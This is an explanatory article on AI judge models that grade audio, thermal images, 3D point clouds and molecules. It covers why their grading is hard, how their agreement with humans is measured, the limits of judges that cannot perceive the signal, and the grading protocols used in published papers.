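# Judge Models for Audio, Thermal Images, 3D Point Clouds and Molecules, and the Shortage of Data to Train Them

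## What a judge model is and why these modalities are hard to grade

A judge model is an AI model that grades the outputs of other models. It receives a question, one or more answers and instructions about what makes an answer good, then scores the answers or chooses between them, often with a written explanation. Researchers adopted this practice, known as LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model), because human graders are slow and expensive. It is now routine for text and ordinary photographs, but much rarer for other modalities (kinds of data), such as sound or molecular structure.

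*FLEX-Judge* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a paper about training a judge on text alone, identifies four modalities with "few effective judge models or publicly available training resources": audio, thermal heatmaps, 3D point clouds and molecular structures. Researchers who need grades in these modalities tend to use a general-purpose judge, a model built for broad use and simply prompted to grade. The paper's example is GPT-4o grading answers about molecules, a modality it cannot take as input.

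### Formats and uses

Suppose a company wants to compare two speech synthesisers. In pairwise judging, the judge gets a recording of the same sentence from each synthesiser and picks the more natural one, or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it gets one recording and gives it a score, such as 4 out of 5.

A judge can grade with or without an answer key. In reference-based grading, if the question is which instrument plays in a clip and the key is "cello", the judge only has to decide whether "a low string instrument, probably a cello" matches. Reference-free grading has no key, so to decide whether "a mournful cello over light rain" describes the clip well, the judge has to work from the clip or a substitute for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends references for factual questions on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. For sound or molecules, a reference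 also lets the judge compare two pieces of text without having to perceive the signal.

A judge model's choice between two answers can depend on which comes first, so *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) runs every pair in both orders and averages the results. The problem is worst when the candidates are nearly equal. In *Judging to Improve* (2026), a vision-language model compared 3D reconstructions of furniture made by the same generator at the same setting, and its choice changed with the order on 15 of 16 pairs. When the generator was given more compute for one reconstruction in each pair, the judge picked that one 89% of the time.

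Most judges are used to score benchmarks. *Projector Is All You Train* (Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff, 2026), for instance, used GPT-5.6 Luna to decide whether a model had named a 3D object correctly. Judges are also used while a model is in use. In best-of-N selection, the model produces N answers and the user gets the one the judge scores highest. Judges also supply training data. When a judge picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt, it creates a preference pair, and training on many such pairs makes the model's outputs more like the preferred ones. A judge is called a reward model when its scores are used to train another model or to select that model's outputs. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences and pointwise judging with reward modelling, where the absolute size of the score matters. A judge's errors do the most harm in training,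 because the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates.

### The four signals

Sound is a change of air pressure over time. A recorder measures it at regular intervals, commonly 16,000 times a second for speech, so a ten-second clip is a list of 160,000 numbers. The words, the speaker's mood, the hum of a refrigerator and the echo of the room are mixed together in that list.

A thermal image is a grid in which each cell holds the infrared radiation arriving from one direction, usually converted into a temperature. The objects themselves give off most of this radiation, whereas an ordinary photograph records mostly reflected light. Thermal images therefore work in the dark, but they lack the colours and much of the texture that people use to recognise things. They can also be very coarse. The frames in *TAP3D* (2026), a system that reconstructs human bodies from heat, measure 62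 by 80 cells.

A point cloud is a list of points on the surface of an object. Iskandar and colleagues use 8,192 points per object, each with three coordinates and three colour values. The order of the points doesn't matter. The list contains no data about the space between the points, so a viewer has to infer the surface.

A molecule is roughly a graph of atoms joined by bonds. Chemists can write that graph as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, in which ethanol is CCO. The arrangement of the atoms in space also matters. Carvone has two mirror-image forms with the same atoms and bonds, but one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. A program that grades generated structures in *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* (2026) therefore checks each molecule's composition, connections, handedness and rough geometry.

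### How a signal gets into a language model

A language model processes a sequence of vectors, which normally represent pieces of words. To add a new modality, engineers usually attach two networks. An encoder turns the signal into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can process.

The point-cloud model of Iskandar and colleagues uses a projector to connect an encoder to a language model. The encoder picks 512 well-spread points and groups each with its nearest neighbours to form a patch. It turns each patch into a vector of 384 numbers and adds one summary vector for the whole object. The projector converts these 513 vectors to the language model's vector size, and the language model reads them alongside the words of the question. Iskandar and colleagues trained only the projector, which took 16 hours on a single graphics processor,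 and their model matched or beat the older PointLLM models at naming and describing objects. Once a good encoder exists, connecting it to a language model takes little compute. Teaching the combined model to grade is a separate step that requires labels.

Some recent models have no separate encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes small models with an audio encoder of 305 million parameters and a 12-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model cuts sound into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 numbers each and projects them straight into the language model. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, found that the first 12 of this model's 48 layers process a recording in nearly the same way whatever text or picture comes with it, so those layers act as an encoder. A judge needs a way to take in the signal,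 and it needs training on that kind of signal, whether or not it has a separate encoder.

Several of the strongest general-purpose models do not accept audio. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists text and images as inputs and marks audio "Not supported". Anthropic's *Models overview*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, also lists only text and images. *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (2026) left the Claude and GPT-5 models out of its benchmark because they lack audio input. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) does list audio, and OpenAI sells separate audio models.

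Instead of leaving a model out, researchers can give it a stand-in input. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) sent Claude Sonnet 5 a transcript together with measurements of pitch, loudness, pauses and speaking rate. *Soloist* (2026), which separates mixed voices, has Qwen3-Omni describe each candidate recording in words. Qwen3.6-27B then ranks the candidates using only those descriptions.

A missing input route is easier to overlook with the other modalities. Any image model accepts a thermal image once software has mapped the temperatures to colours, any text model accepts SMILES, and a point cloud can be rendered as a few pictures. The judge then returns a fluent grade with no error message, whether or not its training prepared it for such input.

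### Why labels cost so much

Training and testing a judge model requires grades from people. Listeners can't skim a recording the way readers skim text, so comparing two thirty-second clips takes a minute. Listeners also disagree, so researchers usually average several people's ratings, typically on a scale from 1 to 5, into a mean opinion score (MOS). This multiplies the listening time by the number of listeners. Ko and colleagues note that scoring standards differ between datasets, so a 3.8 from one panel may not mean the same quality as a 3.8 from another.

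Thermal images take less time to view but more knowledge to interpret. A surface at absolute temperature T radiates εσT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is a physical constant and ε, the emissivity, lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the material. An opaque surface with low emissivity mostly reflects the radiation of its surroundings. For example, if a polished steel pipe with an emissivity of 0.1 is at 100 °C in a room at 20 °C, a camera set for an emissivity of 0.95 will show it at about 32 °C. An untrained annotator would wrongly approve the caption "the pipe is lukewarm". Only someone who knows the material and the camera's settings would catch the error.

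A 3D shape can look perfect from the front and have a hole in the back, so annotators must rotate it or study pictures from several sides. Molecules are even harder to grade, because it takes a chemist to judge whether a description of a structure is right, and many claims about molecules go beyond the structure. For example, a chemist can estimate whether a compound passes through membranes, but measuring this takes a laboratory test such as the parallel artificial membrane permeability assay, which Ko and colleagues use as a task. Each label of this kind requires a sample of the compound and time in the laboratory.

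*Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test of judges across text, images, video and audio, lists 3,000 comparisons and 6,000 scoring tasks with 15 human annotations each, or 135,000 in all. At half a minute per annotation, that would take 1,125 hours. Smaller projects collect fewer annotations. *C3PO* (2026), a benchmark that mixes audio, video and images, split its items among three people for lack of resources, so each item got only one human answer and there is no way to measure how often people agree.

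By comparison, the image judges that Ko and colleagues cite had 113,000 and 150,000 training examples. Developers can cut the cost by having a strong model write the labels, but that requires a model that already grades the modality well, and few such models exist.

### Text about a signal, and the signal itself

"Judging audio" or "judging 3D" can mean two different tasks. In the first, a model describes a signal or answers a question about it, and the judge grades the text. In the second, a model generates a signal, such as a spoken sentence, a 3D chair or a new molecule, and the judge grades the signal.

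The difference matters because text about a signal often allows shortcuts. A reference answer may exist, and some wrong answers give themselves away by being implausible or badly argued. A generated voice offers fewer of these. Its transcript can be perfect while the voice itself is flat or distorted. (Generated molecules are a partial exception, because software can check many of their properties exactly.)

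Pu and colleagues tested the same judges, GPT-4o and four Google models of the Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 generation, on both tasks. The judges' majority vote matched the human choice on 66.6% of pairs when they graded text about images, video or audio, and on 53.4% when they graded generated images, video and audio. These models are old and the figures mix several modalities, but a good result on the first task is poor evidence that a judge will do well on the second.

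### Measuring a judge against people

Researchers usually measure pairwise judging by accuracy, which *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) defines as the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same output as the human annotators. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows whether it includes tied pairs. Random guessing scores one third when ties are included, because there are three possible verdicts, and one half when tied pairs are dropped. In tests by Pu and colleagues, GPT-4o judged text about signals without a detailed rubric and reached 61.2% with ties and 77.6% without them.

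For scores, researchers use correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores, x and y, follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Pearson's coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how closely the two graders' orderings match. Neither coefficient falls just because one grader is stricter throughout. Iskandar and colleagues had three judges score the captions of five 3D models for correctness. GPT-5.6 Luna's averages ran from 4.26 to 6.58 and those of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 2.75 to 3.76. These two judges ranked the five models identically, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1, and the Pearson correlation works out at 0.998. But if the pass threshold were 4, all five models would pass with GPT-5.6 Luna as judge and none would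 pass with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Speech researchers calculate correlation either at the utterance level, by comparing scores for single recordings, or at the system level, by first averaging the scores for all the recordings from each synthesiser. Averaging reduces noise and tends to raise the correlation. Ko and colleagues report a Pearson correlation for Gemini 2.5 Pro of 0.193 on single recordings from SOMOS, a set of rated synthetic speech, and 0.434 on whole systems.

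When graders sort items into categories, raw agreement can flatter them, because two graders who mostly give the same common label will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a person and a judge each sort 100 recordings:

| | Judge: acceptable | Judge: faulty |
|---|---|---|
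| Person: acceptable | 70 | 10 |
| Person: faulty | 10 | 10 |

The judge and the person agree on 80 of the 100 recordings, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.80. Each calls 80% of the recordings acceptable, so by chance they would both say "acceptable" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both say "faulty" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The chance agreement pₑ is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A useless judge that called every recording acceptable would also agree with this person on 80 of the 100, but its kappa would be 0.

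Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference in real data too. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a language-model judge and human annotators agreed on 73.6% of 284 verdicts about audio, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, was only 0.45. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement.

All these measures use human verdicts as the truth, but people disagree, so the fair benchmark for a judge is how often two people agree on the same items. If two listeners choose the same recording 75% of the time, a judge that matches a listener 74% of the time does about as well as a second listener. Disagreement also limits correlations. If the average scores of two equally large panels correlate at 0.81, a judge that scored every recording at its true quality would still correlate at only about √0.81 = 0.9 with either panel.

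## What a judge can know without perceiving the signal

### The accuracy limit

Suppose two recordings contain the same sentence, "That's just great", spoken sincerely in one and sarcastically in the other. The model under test describes the speaker as pleased both times, which is right only for the sincere recording. A deterministic judge that receives only the transcript, the question and the description has identical input in the two cases, so it returns the same verdict and is right exactly once. Random verdicts don't improve on this, because a judge that approves with probability p is right with probability p on the sincere recording and 1 − p on the sarcastic one, which averages one correct verdict out of two.

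The general principle is known as the data-processing inequality. Let Y be the correct verdict, T the text and V the judge's verdict:

I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; T)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The verdict can't reveal more about the right answer than the text does, however capable the judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured the effect with written material. Three judges, whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, checked claims with and without the source documents. Their balanced accuracy, for which chance is 0.5, was 0.565 to 0.587 without the sources and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. The worst judge with the sources scored 19 points higher than the best judge without them.

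Let s be the share of a benchmark's items that the text settles, for instance because a wrong answer is implausible. If the remaining items are like the two recordings, with each verdict correct equally often for the same text, a blind judge gets half of them right. Its best possible accuracy is

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

Suppose a judge can settle 60% of the items in an audio benchmark from the text alone (s = 0.6) and guesses the rest with a 50% chance of being right. It could then score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% without using the audio. If 70% of the remaining answers are correct, a judge that approves all of them reaches 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%. General knowledge raises s by helping the judge settle items from the text, so a stronger language model may score higher on the same benchmark with no better access to the signal.

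One way to check whether a judge uses the signal is to run it again without the signal. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that if replacing every image with one fixed image changes, for example, 8% of verdicts, seeing the real images can account for at most 8 percentage points of accuracy. But a high rate of changed verdicts is only weak evidence that the judge perceives the signal. The four commercial judges in their study changed 77% of verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it came from another item, so part of the effect was a reaction to having no picture.

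Benchmark designers can easily underestimate s. Khanbayov and Kurban built a test from maps with one highlighted state, in which the judge had to spot an explanation that gave the wrong capital. Judges without the map still caught nearly every error, because the explanation named the state. Removing the name from the explanation didn't help, because the question also named the state. After a second fix, the judges could still rule out the wrong capital because it was rarely among the four answer options. Fixing that problem cut the test from 48 items to 22 and lowered the scores of judges without the map to between 36% and 64%.

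Blind verdicts can also do harm when a system acts on them. In an instruction-following test by Kumar and colleagues, the share of requirements a model met fell from 84% to 70% after it revised its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the task. Telling the model to revise without giving it feedback raised the share to 87%. Most real set-ups hide less of the task, but a judge that saw the user's request without the detailed requirements did nearly as much harm.

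### Captions and answer keys

A caption can carry some of the missing information. Suppose it keeps the detail that decides an item with probability q, and the judge guesses when the detail is absent. The limit becomes

s + (1 − s)(1 + q)/2

With s = 0.6 and q = 0.5, accuracy can reach 90% if captions omit details but never get them wrong. If a caption states the deciding detail wrongly with probability w, and the judge believes it, the last factor becomes (1 + q − w)/2. Each wrong detail cancels the gain from one right detail, so with w = 0.2 the limit drops to 86%. Caption errors do more harm if the captioner and the model under test make the same mistakes, because the judge then approves the model's wrong answers.

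The value of q depends on the question. A transcript preserves almost all of a speaker's words but almost no evidence of sarcasm. A front view of a chair shows its colour but not a hole in the back. Without the symbols that mark handedness, the SMILES strings for the spearmint and caraway forms of carvone are identical, so q is zero for any question about which form is present. A stand-in that works well on one benchmark can therefore fail completely on another in the same modality.

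A complete answer key removes the limit. The question, the answer and the key together determine the correct verdict, so s = 1.

Many keys are incomplete. If the key for a recording is "a dog barks" and the model answers "a dog barks while a train passes", the judge can't check whether the train is real. On open-ended tasks, a good answer may also bear little resemblance to the key. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, however, a judge with only a correct reference summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, no better than the 0.565 of a blind judge. Giving a judge the reference as well as the original article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. Their judges worked on text, but descriptions of sounds and 3D objects also have many valid wordings.

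A written answer key usually can't specify what makes a generated voice or 3D shape good. A reference recording or shape can, but the judge then has to perceive two signals instead of one.

### Testing whether the verdict follows the signal

Since accuracy can't establish perception, Khanbayov and Kurban change the image and keep the text. Their procedure for one item runs as follows:

1. Take a chart whose tallest bar is red, and a correct written explanation of an answer about it.
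2. Change one visual claim in the explanation, so that it now calls the tallest bar blue. The text stays fluent.
3. Edit the chart so that the tallest bar really is blue. The false explanation is now true, so the correct verdict on it flips.
4. As a control, re-encode the original chart without changing its content.

The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the share of verdicts that change after the edit, Δ_flip, minus the share that change after the control, Δ_null. A blind judge scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. A judge that is always wrong also scores 1, because its verdicts change with the image too, so the VGS measures use of the image but not accuracy.

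A second measure, the detection rate, does not require an edited image. The judge scores the true and the false explanation against the original chart, and the rate is the share of items on which the true one scores higher.

To link the two measures, let π₁ be the probability that the judge correctly reads the relevant attribute (here the bar's colour) in the original image, and π₂ the same probability for the edited image. The judge prefers the true explanation when it reads the original correctly, so the detection rate equals π₁. Its verdict on the false explanation changes when it reads the new colour in the edited chart, so Δ_flip equals π₂. Subtracting gives

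π₁ − π₂ = (detection rate − VGS) − Δ_null

The left side measures how much less accurately the judge reads the edited images than the originals. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, had a detection rate of 0.65 on charts, a VGS of 0.21 and a Δ_null of 0.03. It read the attribute correctly in 65% of the original charts and 24% of the edited ones, a difference of 0.41.

A low VGS could therefore mean that the judge ignores images altogether, or that it uses them but fails to register this particular edit. Khanbayov and Kurban call this ambiguity the perceptibility confound. A detection rate above one half points to the second explanation, because a blind judge that compares two equally plausible texts can't prefer the true one more than half the time. Failing to register an edit here includes cases where the judge's encoder picks up the new colour but its verdict still follows what the text suggests.

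The identity needs three assumptions. The image must affect the verdict only by determining whether the judge's reading of one attribute matches the claim. The true and false explanations must be equally plausible as text. Finally, a judge that misreads the original must never read the false value. This last assumption fails when an attribute has only two possible values, as in two of the four datasets, because every misreading then gives the false value.

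Khanbayov and Kurban audited nine judges on 100 charts, 104 items from a test of visual hallucination, 16 figures and 22 maps. These are the averages over the four datasets:

| Judge | VGS | Detection rate | π₁ − π₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
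| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

On the two larger datasets, every judge's detection rate was above the VGS, by 0.32 on average, and the median ratio of π₂ to π₁ was 0.54. Khanbayov and Kurban derived the theory after seeing this pattern, so they wrote down a prediction for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and it held on all four datasets. Eight of the original nine judges were a generation behind the frontier. The newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, tested in August 2026, had the best scores on both measures.

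In six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the VGS was below 0.20 and the detection rate was above one half. Khanbayov and Kurban count these as proven false alarms, cases in which an auditor would wrongly reject a judge that uses the image. That seems too strong for four of them, because their detection rates were between 0.51 and 0.58 on at most 104 items, which a blind judge could reach by luck. The most striking case is Llama-3.2-Vision on maps, with a detection rate of 1.00 and a VGS of 0. It does use the maps, since its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit. Its VGS was still 0 because its scores rarely crossed the threshold that turned them into verdicts.

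Neither measure predicted how well a judge selects answers. VisualPRM-8B did far better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both, but when the judges picked the best of several explanations of a chart, VisualPRM-8B chose a visually wrong one 42% of the time, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

All of these tests used ordinary images, charts and maps. The algebra would work for any signal that can be edited one attribute at a time, and experiments on audio judges already change the voice while keeping the words. But applying the numbers to other modalities is an inference, and the confound could well be worse there. For example, if a thermal image uses a colour scale from 0 to 100 °C, an edit of 2 °C moves the colour by only 2% of the scale. An edit to the back of a 3D chair changes nothing in a picture taken from the front.

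### How many human labels a judge can save

An imperfect judge might still be useful if researchers combine many of its verdicts with a few human labels, but they can't simply average the verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. It would score a model at 60% if the true score were 50%, and at 84% if the true score were 90%, so a 40-point gap between two models would shrink to 24 points.

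The standard correction, prediction-powered inference, averages the judge's verdicts over a large set of items and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on a small labelled set. The resulting estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. The judge can make the estimate more precise, so fewer human labels are needed for the same margin of error.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many fewer. Let ρ be the Pearson correlation between human and judge verdicts, with each verdict coded as 0 or 1. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the effective number of human labels grows by a factor of at most

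1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are correct. The factor is then at most 2, so an evaluation that needs 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

The saving is often much smaller. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts 85% of its correct answers and rejects 60% of its incorrect ones, the judge agrees with the human labels on 80% of answers. But ρ² is only 0.18, so the number of human labels needed falls only from 1,000 to about 820. A judge that approves answers at random saves nothing, however often it agrees with the human labels, because ρ is 0.

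Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbot answers. When judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when the strongest models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B and stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. The limit is a theorem, so it also applies to newer judges, in any modality, that meet its conditions.

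Savings could be larger where the theorem's assumptions don't hold. It assumes that researchers choose the items for human labelling at random, and that grading is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the cap rises to 4. Dorner and colleagues expect the biggest gains where grading is much easier than the task, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. That data is missing for audio, thermal images, 3D shapes and molecules.

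Later papers don't dispute the theorem, but most look for savings where its random-sampling condition doesn't apply. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) choose each question based on earlier answers and older models' results. Without using a judge, they match the precision of random sampling with up to five times fewer questions. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), which combines a cheap rater with an expensive one, finds that the benefit depends partly on how unevenly the cheap rater's errors are spread.

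A blind judge's errors all fall on items that the text doesn't settle. If half of the model's answers are correct, the earlier judge with s = 0.6 and 80% accuracy has ρ = 0.6. With random sampling, researchers using this judge would need 640 human labels to match the precision of 1,000 human labels alone. If they knew exactly which items the text settles, they could trust the judge on those and use human labels only on the other 40%, which would reduce the number needed to 160.

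In practice they would have to guess which items those are, probably from the judge's confidence. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* that, on text, directing labels away from items with confident scores sometimes increased the error, because people disagreed with each other or with the judge on those items more than the scores suggested. They recommend the simpler method of sorting items into groups by the judge's score, labelling the same proportion of each group and averaging the human labels. With ten groups, further statistical correction reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5%.

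## How published papers grade audio, thermal, 3D and molecular models

When a judge model can't take in a signal, researchers instead give it a text notation such as SMILES, pictures rendered from the data, a caption or transcript, or a reference answer. Many protocols combine two of these. The papers described here are a selection, so they show how each method works but not how common it is.

| Stand-in | What it keeps | What it loses |
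|---|---|---|
| Text notation | A molecule's atoms and bonds, and its handedness if the notation marks it | The shape the molecule takes in space, and anything only a laboratory can measure |
| Rendered pictures | Colours and outlines from the chosen sides, or the pattern of warm and cool areas | Hidden surfaces, exact dimensions, exact temperatures |
| Caption or transcript | The spoken words, or whatever the writer noticed | Tone of voice, and every detail the writer skipped |
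| Reference answer | The facts that the author of the key thought the question needed | Correct details that the key omits |

### Text notations for molecules

*Mol-LLaMA* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2025) trained a language model with two molecular encoders, one for the graph of bonds and one for the atoms' 3D positions. To test it, the paper used 100 representative molecules from PubChem, a public chemical database. Each model explained the molecules' structural, chemical and biological features, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

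For each question, GPT-4o received the question, two models' answers, the molecule's PubChem description and its IUPAC name, a systematic chemical name such as "(2R)-2-amino-3-methylsulfanylpropanoic acid". GPT-4o scored each answer for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail and overall quality, and explained its scores. Kim and colleagues then divided each model's score by the score GPT-4o gave its own answer, and averaged three runs. A result above 1 means GPT-4o rated the other model's answer above its own.

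GPT-4o graded without a molecular graph or coordinates, but a full systematic name specifies which atoms are bonded to which, and the "2R" in the example gives the handedness. The formal limit on blind judges therefore hardly applies to questions about structure. However, GPT-4o may not decode such notations reliably. When asked to describe the anti-anxiety drug bromazepam from its SMILES string, it called the drug a quinazoline with two carbonyl groups, when it is a benzodiazepine with one. As a judge, GPT-4o also had the PubChem description, which calls bromazepam a benzodiazepine, so it could have caught this mistake.

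The descriptions also help in checking facts that the structure doesn't contain. Kim and colleagues present Mol-LLaMA's answer about the antifungal drug nystatin as a success, but it attributes the drug to "the fungus *Streptomyces nodosus*". The PubChem description gives the source as a bacterium, *Streptomyces noursei*. But the descriptions are incomplete. Mol-LLaMA's answer about adenosine mentions effects on insulin, immune cells and neurons that are missing from PubChem, and Kim and colleagues cite the scientific literature to support them. GPT-4o would have had to judge such claims from memory.

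A second objection is that GPT-4o was grading its own answers. If it favoured them, every other model's ratio would be too low, but the results don't suggest a strong bias. The better version of Mol-LLaMA had overall ratios of 1.125 for structure, 1.251 for chemistry and 1.744 for biology. Its ratio for accuracy in biology was 2.03, which is possible only if GPT-4o typically gave its own answers half marks or less.

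A bias towards Mol-LLaMA is harder to rule out, because GPT-4o also wrote its training data. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o write explanations and conversations from IUPAC names and PubChem descriptions, using 100,000 molecules for each of four kinds of text. GPT-4o then rated the factual accuracy of each text from 1 to 4, checking it only against the IUPAC name. They kept the 284,000 texts that scored 4. Many of the training instructions closely resemble the test questions. Mol-LLaMA therefore learned to answer such questions from texts that GPT-4o had written and rated highly, which may have given it an advantage over the other molecular models.

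Dividing by GPT-4o's score also makes the results harder to compare across topics. A two-point lead gives a ratio of 1.5 if GPT-4o scores 4, but only 1.25 if it scores 8. All 11 models in the comparison had higher ratios for biology than for structure, including general models not trained on molecules. The most likely reason is that GPT-4o gave its own biology answers low scores. The ratio of 1.744 is therefore poor evidence that Mol-LLaMA is better at biology than at structure.

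In a second test, Kim and colleagues gave the judge less information. Models predicted whether a molecule passes easily through an artificial membrane, and laboratory results determined whether each prediction was right. GPT-4o graded only the reasoning, from 1 to 10 for soundness and for helpfulness. It had the molecule's SMILES string but no reference. When asked to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 8B predicted correctly 46% of the time and had a relative soundness score of 0.795. LLaMo, a molecular model, was correct 64% of the time but scored 0.254, because it usually gave a prediction without an explanation. These scores measure how convincing the reasoning looks to GPT-4o, which can be very different from whether it leads to the right answer.

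In *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave their judge a molecule's SMILES string, a reference description and the model's description, and had it return a score from 1 to 10. A 10 required a match on all key points, such as functional groups, chemical class and biological roles. A description of the wrong type of compound received 2 or 3. They instructed the judge to grade only by comparison with the reference, so it could follow the instructions without reading the SMILES string.

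Such a judge is less sensitive to wording than older measures that count shared words. With a more elaborate method for producing descriptions, GPT-4.1's word overlap with the references fell from 0.42 to 0.20, but the judge's average score stayed at 6.63. But the test had only 30 molecules. If one description's score dropped from 10 to 1, the average would fall by 0.3, and the averages of the three main models under the simplest method differed by only 0.44.

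### Reference captions for 3D objects

The usual protocol for grading 3D captions comes from the PointLLM project. A model describes an object, and GPT-4 compares the description with one written by a person, without receiving the 3D object itself. *MiniGPT-3D* (Tang, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied this protocol to 200 objects from Objaverse, a large library of 3D models. It used the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 as earlier papers to keep the comparison fair.

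Incomplete references are a problem here too. For one object, the reference was "A cartoon black monster like a dragon", while MiniGPT-3D described a fearsome black dinosaur with sharp claws and long black fangs. A judge can decide whether "dinosaur" is close enough to "dragon", but it cannot check from this reference whether the claws and fangs exist.

Tang and colleagues also had volunteers look at the objects. The volunteers gave each caption one point for every correct attribute and counted the invented ones separately. Precision is the correct share of the total:

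precision = correct / (correct + invented)

MiniGPT-3D averaged 3.50 correct attributes and 0.71 invented ones per caption, so its precision was 3.50 / 4.21 = 83%. This method catches invented details that comparing two captions can miss, but someone has to look at every object.

*4DPC²hat* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended the GPT-4 protocol to moving point clouds of 16 frames each. The test set had 4,000 objects, but GPT-4 graded only a random 200 because of the cost. A sample of 200 is enough to establish large differences, such as the new model's caption score of 73.3 against 54.7 for the next best, but it is less suited to small ones. If the scores of individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on an average would be about 3.5 points. Two ways of using the same extra training data scored 78.0 and 75.9, a gap smaller than that margin.

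Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, drafted captions for this test's references from rendered images. People checked and corrected the captions, and a language model turned them into questions and answers. GPT-4 then compared each model's output with these references, so errors at any earlier stage could affect its verdicts. Zhang and colleagues also trained their own model on captions made the same way, so part of its lead over older models may come from learning the references' style.

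Another way to make the protocol more reliable is to use several judges. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PointLLM-R*, gave PointLLM's grading prompt to four judges from different companies. These are the scores of the original 7-billion-parameter PointLLM and of PointLLM-R, a version trained to reason in steps:

| Judge | PointLLM-7B | PointLLM-R | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.7 | 56.8 | 10.1 |
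| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.3 | 59.6 | 5.3 |
| Qwen-Flash | 49.4 | 62.2 | 12.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 41.8 | 54.6 | 12.7 |

All four judges ranked the six models in the same order, although their estimates of the improvement differed by more than a factor of two. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one judge's biases. The agreement doesn't guard against faulty references, because all four judges used the same ones, taken from Cap3D, a collection of machine-written captions. For a separate naming test on scanned everyday objects, GPT-5.2 wrote the references from four rendered views.

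Scores from different papers are not comparable, even with the same judge. ShapeLLM-13B, another model for 3D objects, scored 48.94 in tests by Tang and colleagues and 29.64 in tests by Chen and colleagues, both judged by the June 2023 version of GPT-4. PointLLM-13B hardly changed, from 48.15 to 48.05, so the two models' ranking reversed. The two tests used different references and different numbers of objects, and ShapeLLM may also have been set up differently. It is unclear which of these caused the drop.

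### Rendered pictures of shapes and heat

Rendered pictures let a judge check details that a reference caption omits. Iskandar and colleagues showed three judges images of each object from several sides and asked them to count correct and invented details, much as the volunteers had. The top-ranked model can depend on whether captions are scored by correctness or precision. All three judges scored the model built on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 highest for correctness, but the one built on the 4-billion-parameter version highest for precision. The larger model's captions contained slightly more correct details but more invented ones too.

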